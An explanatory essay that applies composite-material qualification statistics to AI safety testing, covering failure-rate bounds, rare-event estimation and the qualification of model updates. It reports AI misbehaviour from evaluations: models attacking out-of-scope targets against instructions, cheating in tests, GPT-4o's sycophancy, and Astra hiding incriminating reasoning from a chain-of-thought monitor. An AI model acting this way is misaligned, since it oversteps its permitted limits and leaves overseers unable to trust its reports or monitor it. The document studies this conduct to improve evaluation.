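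Other results show that a small model can be misleading about a larger one. The larger BERT had about 100 times as much true variance between fine-tuning runs as the smaller one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English grammar, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%. A developer who had repeated the training only with the smaller model would not have seen that the larger models split into two groups.

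Developers can also save money by repeating only the fine-tuning or post-training, even with very large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* includes two fine-tuning runs of a model with 671 billion parameters. But this method leaves out the variation from pretraining. Chang and colleagues report that post-training seeds account for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that arise within a recipe. A developer who repeated only that stage would therefore see about 60% of the true standard deviation in average failure rates. The developer would also see almost none of the variation in which prompts work, since models from the same pretraining run have a correlation of 0.984.

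Cheaper runs could still provide a correction like NCAMP's, which adds scatter from experience with other composites when the coupons seem too uniform. A developer would test one large model thoroughly and borrow the standard deviation between runs from smaller models. If failure rates are normally distributed and the borrowed figure is right, the upper bound for 90% of runs with 95% confidence is

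measured failure rate + (1.282 + 1.645) × borrowed standard deviation

For a measured rate of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point taken from small models, the bound is 4.9%. If the true standard deviation for large models were two points, the same calculation would give a valid bound only 57% of the time. A developer who published such a bound would need good evidence that large models don't vary much more than small ones. That evidence would have to come from repeated pretraining runs of models larger than those Chang and colleagues used.

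## How low a failure rate can testing establish for an AI model?

A developer can avoid the question of how training runs differ by testing the very model it will release. It still has to show that this model fails rarely enough, and each test shows only whether a response passes or fails, which is less information than the breaking stress an aircraft company measures from a coupon. A 1% failure rate would also be far too high for serious harms. Aircraft designers can accept that 1% of a material falls below its allowable because a weak sheet usually still carries the load, whereas a model's failure is itself the unacceptable event.

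### How many passes it takes

The argument that gave 299 coupons for a distribution-free T99 also sets the number of tests for a model. After n independent passes in a row, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if (1 − p)ⁿ is 5% or less. For lower rates the numbers grow quickly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
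| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A close approximation is the rule of three: after n passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n.

If k of the n tests fail, the exact binomial bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For rare failures the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. Showing a rate below 1% takes 473 tests if one fails and 628 if two fail. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) gives almost the same numbers, 472 and 626, from a Bayesian calculation meant for simulations of nuclear and other plants.

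The developer has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose it plans 299 tests but adds 174 more, for a total of 473, if there is a single failure. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would then qualify 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 responses from one version of a fine-tuned model. That count gives a 95% upper bound of 14.4 failures per 100,000 responses.

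Whether such a rate is low enough depends on how many people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of uses times the failure rate. If 1.2 billion people each used a chatbot once a week, one failure per million uses would mean 1,200 failures a week. The total also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, and the broadest also counts all other non-refusals and gibberish.

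### Related prompts count for less

These sample sizes assume independent tests, which prompts from one template are not, and neither are repeated answers to one prompt. The composites handbook's formula for the effective number of coupons works here too. It divides the number of tests by what survey statisticians call the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to evaluations:

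design effect = 1 + (J − 1) × ρ

J is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same template. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second prompt from a template fails, given that the first one did.

Suppose a developer writes 500 templates, makes 20 prompts from each, and sees no failures in 10,000 tests. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the tests are equivalent to about 2,080 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.14% instead of 0.03%. Making more prompts from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective number of tests can't exceed 500/0.2 = 2,500. The developer would need about 2,400 templates of 20 prompts each to reach 0.03%.

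If the model passes every test, the developer can't estimate ρ, because there are no failures to compare. The developer then has to use a value from earlier models or count each template as a single test, which raises the bound to 0.6%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation could lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

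When some tests fail, analysts can estimate the error by resampling whole groups of related prompts, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouping tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

### The same problem in flight software and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so seeing one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

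Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Reliability improves so slowly because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running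 the software for a long time afterwards.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does a similar calculation for self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work, gives the American death rate as about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

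Chatbots are easier to test than cars or flight software. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. A language model partly fits that description, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. If each response took one second, a thousand copies would produce 3 million responses in 50 minutes.

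Checking the responses is harder. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. A grading program that wrongly flagged 1% of good responses would send about 30,000 out of 3 million to human reviewers. If it also missed half of the real failures, a test with no confirmed failures would support a bound of two failures per million instead of one.

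Even passing 3 million tests without a failure gives limited assurance at the scale of a popular chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failure should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again without failing. After 3 million passes, there would therefore be about an even chance of a failure in the next 3 million uses, which a chatbot with 1.2 billion uses a week reaches in 25 minutes.

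### Adding justified belief to the tests

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message posted to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, replies to Kalra and Paddock that nobody releases a safety-critical product knowing nothing about it. Manufacturers take many precautions before a car's first journey, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

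Bayesian inference combines a prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which few assessors could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use whichever distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out an early case in which an expert makes a single claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

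Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. Before testing, it can justify 90% confidence that the rate is no more than one in ten million. The least favourable distribution then has a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in ten million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in a million. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the model meets the target is

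0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 tests, compared with 3 million for the binomial bound. With a prior confidence of 50%, the developer would need 3.3 million tests, and with 10% it would need 5.7 million, so weak prior confidence doesn't reduce the number of tests below what the binomial bound requires.

The belief also has to concern a rate well below the target. Suppose the developer's only belief was that the rate had a 90% chance of being at most one in a million. The least favourable distribution would then put 90% of the probability at one in a million and the other 10% just above it. No number of passed tests could distinguish the two rates, so the probability would stay at 90%.

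One possible basis that Littlewood and Strigini examine for a strong belief that a product meets its requirement is a record of earlier products from the same process. If all n of them met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion about the process, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. But someone must have shown that each earlier product met the requirement, and the new product has to be similar enough to be counted with them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

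An AI developer might get such a record from the use of earlier models. Thirty million monitored uses of one model without a failure would support a failure rate below one in ten million for that model. Eight models with that record would give a 90% probability that the next model's rate is also that low, if all nine came from the same population. Developers could also use each other's published measurements as prior evidence, then strengthen it with their own tests. But as the previous section explained, developers change their training recipes, so the earlier models may come from a different population than the next one.

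### Why measured strength needs fewer tests

Aircraft companies don't need 3 million coupons, partly because they measure the stress at which each coupon breaks. Suppose a company needs a material that can withstand 75 ksi. A laboratory could load 18 coupons to 75 ksi and stop. If all 18 held, the binomial bound would show only that less than about 15% of the material is weaker than that.

Breaking the coupons establishes a much lower failure rate than only checking whether each one survives 75 ksi. The 18 room-temperature coupons in the earlier examples had a mean strength of 98.2 ksi and a standard deviation of 3.9 ksi, which puts the mean about six standard deviations above 75 ksi. If strengths are normally distributed, the calculation behind T99 gives 95% confidence that less than 0.01% of the material would fail at 75 ksi. The normal curve may be wrong that far into the tail, but the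 analyst at least has 18 measured margins from which to extend it, which pass/fail results would not provide.

Engineers can also test a part under more stress than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works only if there is an identifiable stress and the system responds to it without sudden jumps. Software usually has neither property. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, rather than because a stress is too high.

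*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares harmful requests with 25 rewritten versions of them and finds that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A language model's refusal of one version is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another, even if the two look alike to a person.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

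The randomness in language models' responses does offer one kind of measurable margin. A prompt that has just produced a refusal may produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

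1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

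In an invented example with two data points, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the riskiest has one of 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so −ln p shrinks by a third between the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts and the riskiest 1 in 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every further factor of ten, the forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. If the riskiest test prompt had been at 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 4.4%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

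The main experiment used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on models from 2024. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts were checked against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

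A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and gave too low a forecast 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. That is an important advantage for safety, though a third of the Gumbel forecasts would still have made the model look safer than it was.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one-half.

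Small probabilities add up across many prompts, so the riskiest prompt isn't the only concern. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started with 1,000 prompts.

The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts, where nobody could check it by counting failures. The forecasts also have no confidence level, and they include no equivalent of the tolerance factor in an A-basis value. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Until someone adds them,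 a developer can use a forecast as a warning that failures are coming, but not as an upper bound on their number.

### Finding rare outputs and weighting them

A second approach, importance sampling, estimates the failure rate itself by testing more of the prompts likely to cause failures and then correcting for their overrepresentation. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a risky kind, and a model fails on 10% of those and on no others. Its failure rate is one in a million, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly contain no failures. A developer who tested 1,000 risky prompts would see about 100 failures, and multiplying that 10% by 1/100,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. In general, the method weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of prompt x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test.

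Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried two versions of importance sampling on very small models. The first adjusts the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt separately. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts and favours those that bring the model closer to the rare output.

They compared these with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any failures. It takes the model's internal activations just before the output and splits them into two parts that it treats as independent. It then recombines the parts from 65,536 samples in every possible way, which produces about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these that would lead to the rare output.

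The rare output was a single chosen token, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could use roughly 65,536 runs. The table gives the average loss, where zero is perfect. A loss of 1.5 means an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
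|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even these losses make the methods look better than they would in practice. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and a developer working on a real model wouldn't know those probabilities. Their prompts were also strings of independently chosen tokens, but the failures that worry developers usually involve long responses or series of actions.

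Importance sampling will also usually underestimate the failure rate if the search misses a kind of prompt on which the model fails, and the results won't show the error. Activation extrapolation avoids the search but assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that its accuracy stopped improving with more samples, which suggests that this assumption is the main problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two parts are uncorrelated but can still be related in their extreme values, which mainly causes overestimation.

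That paper instead uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, the probability of reaching the sixth level at the same rate is one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while the model is writing. It uses the model's internal activations to periodically move sampling effort to the partly written responses that seem most likely to end in failure. It reports better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models. All the text still comes from the original model, so the method doesn't require training a second one to look for failures.

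Direct counts remain the best check on such estimates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* compares its extrapolated rates with counts, including the 8 failures in 100,000. Its uncertainty bands don't account for the possibility that the true relationship is curved or that the choice of starting points affects the result. A count can expose either error at a rate of 8 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton could count failures at a rate of one in a billion only because their models were tiny, so an estimate that low for a large model would rest almost entirely on the method's assumptions.

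## Can an updated model be qualified by comparing it with the old one?

A developer that has run millions of tests on one model will want to keep using the results after it updates the model. Composite makers can do this with an equivalency test, which compares only about eight new coupons for each strength with the original data. Engineers trust the test only for minor changes, such as a longer hold during the cure, because long experience has shown that those changes have small effects. AI developers would need similar experience before they could call a change minor.

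### Which changes could count as minor?

Developers change a released model in at least five ways. They train the weights further, compress them by storing each number less precisely, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), connect the model to new tools, or replace it with a successor.

Compression looks most like a minor change because it is meant to make the model cheaper to run without changing its answers. The developer can check this by giving both versions the same prompts, but versions that agree on nearly every prompt could still differ on the few that the original only just refused.

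A new system prompt can substantially change a model's behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out its use.

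The same change can also affect two models differently. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A developer who assumed the policy would work as well on Astra as on Sol would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

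An updated model with new tools can fail in ways the old model could not, so there is no earlier rate for those failures to compare against. A successor with new pretraining is like a laminate with a new resin, which the equivalency test does not cover.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers train models further so often that this would be the most useful change to treat as minor. Doing so would be reasonable if training on one subject mostly affected answers about that subject. The clearest evidence against this is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples also worsens answers to unrelated questions.

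*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes the damage from narrow training as broad but uneven, so a comparison on a few questions could easily miss it. As a partial explanation, the paper reports that the training shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation prompts. The activations a question produced before training also helped predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to use the old model to choose which questions to test on the new one, but only from among those someone has thought to include.

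Even training on harmless data made Fraser and colleagues' models comply with more unsafe requests. Fine-tuning may also undo a safeguard built into pretraining. In a summary of its October 2026 tests on biological models, AISI says that filtering the pretraining data worked but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

These experiments show that a small amount of training can have wide effects. But researchers often choose the data to produce such effects, so the experiments don't show how often a developer's routine update goes wrong.

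### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A routine update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

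OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Results were generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't an explicit item |
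| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Harm to ordinary users from excessive agreement |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users liked the update, which is also what flattery would produce |

More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model. The experts' unease was the one useful warning. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

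The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score used in training to determine which responses to encourage) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is a serious problem for any list of minor changes, because several of them may add up to a major one.

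OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release. The new tests cover the failure OpenAI now knows about, but the next update could change another behaviour that nobody measures.

### A worked comparison

If a developer does know which behaviour to compare, it can use ordinary statistics. In September 2026 AISI published a comparison of Astra with two predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, in simulated cybersecurity tests, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for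 GPT-5.5.

Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. If it was the same for Astra and Sol, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. On that assumption, and treating the runs as independent:

difference = 14/48 − 3/48 = 22.9 percentage points

standard error = √(0.292 × 0.708/48 + 0.0625 × 0.9375/48) = 7.4 points

95% interval = 22.9 ± 1.96 × 7.4, or about 8 to 37 points

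With 500 runs per model, the interval would narrow to 18 to 27 points, so Astra does worse on this test either way. The 29.2% is much higher than the system card's 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack. The comparison with Sol is fair only if AISI treated both models alike.

A small difference is harder to interpret. In another set of AISI tests, reported by The Decoder, models looked for hidden strings in simulated computer systems and sometimes broke the rules to find them. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. If GPT-5.5 and Sol also had 475 runs each, they cheated 54 and 60 times, a difference of 1.3 points with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 5.4. Sol would pass the kind of test used for composites, because the results give no strong evidence of a change. But they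 are also compatible with a five-point rise, which would increase the cheating rate by nearly half.

To claim that there has been no increase, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, with the margin set in advance at the largest rise it would tolerate. The new model passes if

new rate − old rate + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the old model fails 6.25% of the time, as Sol did if the count of 48 is right, and the new one is truly no worse. To have a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly this many runs:

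| Largest tolerable increase | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 100 |
| 5 points | 400 |
| 2 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 10,000 |

With 48 runs per model, the smallest margin the developer could have set was about 14 points, which would allow the failure rate to more than triple.

Running this many tests is expensive when the tasks are long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $429 for Astra to break into a simulated company network. At that price, testing one model 2,500 times would cost over $1 million.

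### Why comparison doesn't save tests

The composite test needs few new coupons because each breaking stress provides a lot of information and the original coupons have already been broken. A pass/fail test of a rare failure provides much less information, and often the original model's tests haven't already been done. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and the developer wants to show that its replacement fails less than twice in a million. If the replacement is as good as the original, the developer needs about 17 million tests of each model to have a 90% chance of showing this. Testing only the new model against a fixed limit of two in a million would take about 9 million tests, or about a quarter of the total, because the developer wouldn't have to measure the old rate too.

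Reusing old results could reduce the amount of testing if they came from the same test, but often they don't. OpenAI warns that its policies, grading programs and data sets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores directly with those in earlier system cards. Its figures for previously released models may also come from later versions than the ones it launched. A materials laboratory whose test kept changing in this way would have to break new coupons of the old material for every comparison.

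Testing both models on the same tasks is better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each of two models, Sol and Astra. An automated monitor for serious misbehaviour flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra is 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, the monitor may be worse at detecting misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. It relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

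### The answer depends on the property

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and most of its tests support this. In one of them, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult cyber problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra was several times worse than Sol in AISI's simulation, which closely resembles this test and also combined a hard cyber task with a tempting target out of scope.

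Both results can be correct. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of what it attempts, so part of the increase may come from skill. The forbidden targets also differed: one was part of the test system and the other was on the simulated internet. But a developer would have declared the new model safer at staying within its task after running only the first comparison, and rejected it after running only the second. OpenAI says that zero attacks on the planted target doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

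Composite engineers can also find that a changed material is better in one property and worse in another, but they have an agreed list of strengths and stiffnesses to compare, based on how structures fail. No such list exists for the behaviour of a language model, and AISI describes how to find failures that have not occurred in earlier models as an open technical question.

### Successors after Astra

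According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because its safeguards might not be enough for future models. Version numbers don't show how much a model's behaviour has changed, so GPT-6.1 may differ from GPT-6 more than its name suggests. An outsider would need test results for both models to tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6 or was only more capable of doing harm.

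OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the simulated company network, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 both succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security. The two Astra models would count as equivalent in a pass/fail comparison, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, which would leave defenders less time to detect an attack before it succeeds. When comparing capabilities, developers can sometimes measure a quantity, such as time, that still shows change after the success rate has reached 100%.

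OpenAI pointed out in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and said the public model had stricter cyber safeguards. Stricter safeguards are a reason to expect less misuse, but they also make the public model different from the one AISI tested, so someone has to show that AISI's results are good evidence about the public model.

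### What triggers a new evaluation

American medical-device law has the closest thing to a list of permitted changes. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application. In its guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to describe each change, provide a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Such a plan suits a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, because the manufacturer can state which measures of performance must not fall. A general chatbot has too many uses for a plan to cover them in the same detail.

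The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use computing power instead. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This rule determines which company is responsible, but it would be a poor test of whether behaviour has changed, since the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment needs only a tiny fraction of that amount.

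OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, ties safeguards to measured capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber capabilities, based on a few days of new results and expert assessments. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, which requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. A trigger based on test results is better than one based on computing power because it responds to what the model can do, but it works only if the company runs the right test after each change. In 2025, OpenAI reserved its severe-risk tests for "potentially frontier models", which left the company to judge which updates qualified.

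### What a process specification would record

An AI developer that wanted to rely on a test as small as the composite one would first need similar controls on how it makes its models, starting with an equivalent of the process specification. It would have to record at least:

- the pretraining data, how the developer filtered it, and which pretraining run the model comes from
- the data, reward signals and relative weights used in later training, and the order of the stages
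- the code, settings, random seeds and hardware
- how the developer chose the released version from the candidates, and any compression afterwards
- the system prompt, tools and safeguards, with an exact identifier for each version

Developers disclose little of this. The data and training section of Astra's system card says that OpenAI trained the model on diverse data sets, which it filtered partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The section doesn't list the data sets or the reward signals. The card attributes the better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to the grading of responses, but an outsider can't tell what those changes were.

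The best argument for requiring such a record is that it helps people choose the right tests. A reviewer who saw that the GPT-4o update had added a reward for users' approval would have had an obvious reason to check for flattery. Records from many updates would also show which changes have small effects, which people need to know before they can write a list of minor changes.

Developers can object that publishing the record would expose their most valuable trade secrets and might help attackers. Composite suppliers handle a similar problem by keeping the recipe under revision control and letting customers audit it. A stronger objection is that the record wouldn't fully determine the model's behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that even repeating a run with the same seed produced a noticeably different model, and nobody yet knows which entries matter most for safety. Requiring developers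 to freeze their recipes would also stop them from fixing known faults. They could instead be required to record changes and show them to an auditor in confidence, but each new set of weights would still need its own tests.

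## Can reductions for heat and moisture be copied for AI deployment conditions?

Even a developer who tests every new set of weights can't test it in every situation where customers will use it. Aircraft companies have a similar problem, because a wing that leaves the factory dry may spend years in tropical heat and humidity. They test coupons in a few extreme conditions and use the results to lower the allowable by a ratio called a knockdown factor. If AI models behaved the same way, a developer could measure a failure rate once, in English with short prompts, and multiply it by published factors for other languages, longer documents or new tools.

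### How laboratories measure heat and moisture

In the 2001 plan by Tomblin and colleagues, the laboratory tests coupons cold, at room temperature, hot and dry, and hot and wet. Epoxy absorbs water very slowly at room temperature, so the laboratory keeps the coupons for the hot, wet tests at 145°F (63°C) and 85% relative humidity to speed up absorption. The coupons' glued-on tabs would distort their weight gain, so the laboratory instead weighs a companion piece about an inch square from the same panel. Soaking ends when two readings a week apart differ by less than 0.05% of the piece's original weight. The material is then at moisture equilibrium, which means it holds about as much water as it ever would in air that humid.

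The compression results from the earlier sections give these ratios:

| Condition | Temperature | Mean strength | Ratio to room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, dry | −65°F (−54°C) | 107.0 ksi | 1.09 |
| Room temperature, dry | 70°F (21°C) | 98.2 ksi | 1.00 |
| Hot, dry | 180°F (82°C) | 78.5 ksi | 0.80 |
| Hot, wet | 180°F (82°C) | 61.1 ksi | 0.62 |

The pooled B-basis value falls in the same proportion, from 87.0 to 54.1 ksi. A part with a stress of 75 ksi at ultimate load would have a margin of 16% at room temperature but −28% when hot and wet. The designer would have to make the part about 39% thicker.

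### Why four conditions are enough

This works partly because the manufacturer sets limits on an aircraft's operating conditions and pilots observe them. The FAA's 2003 advisory circular calls for design values that cover the extremes within those limits. Its example of the hottest case is a control surface heated by direct and reflected sunlight and by a black runway on the hottest day. Engineers can calculate that temperature. They also usually know which combination of conditions is worst for each property. For compression strength, it is heat with moisture.

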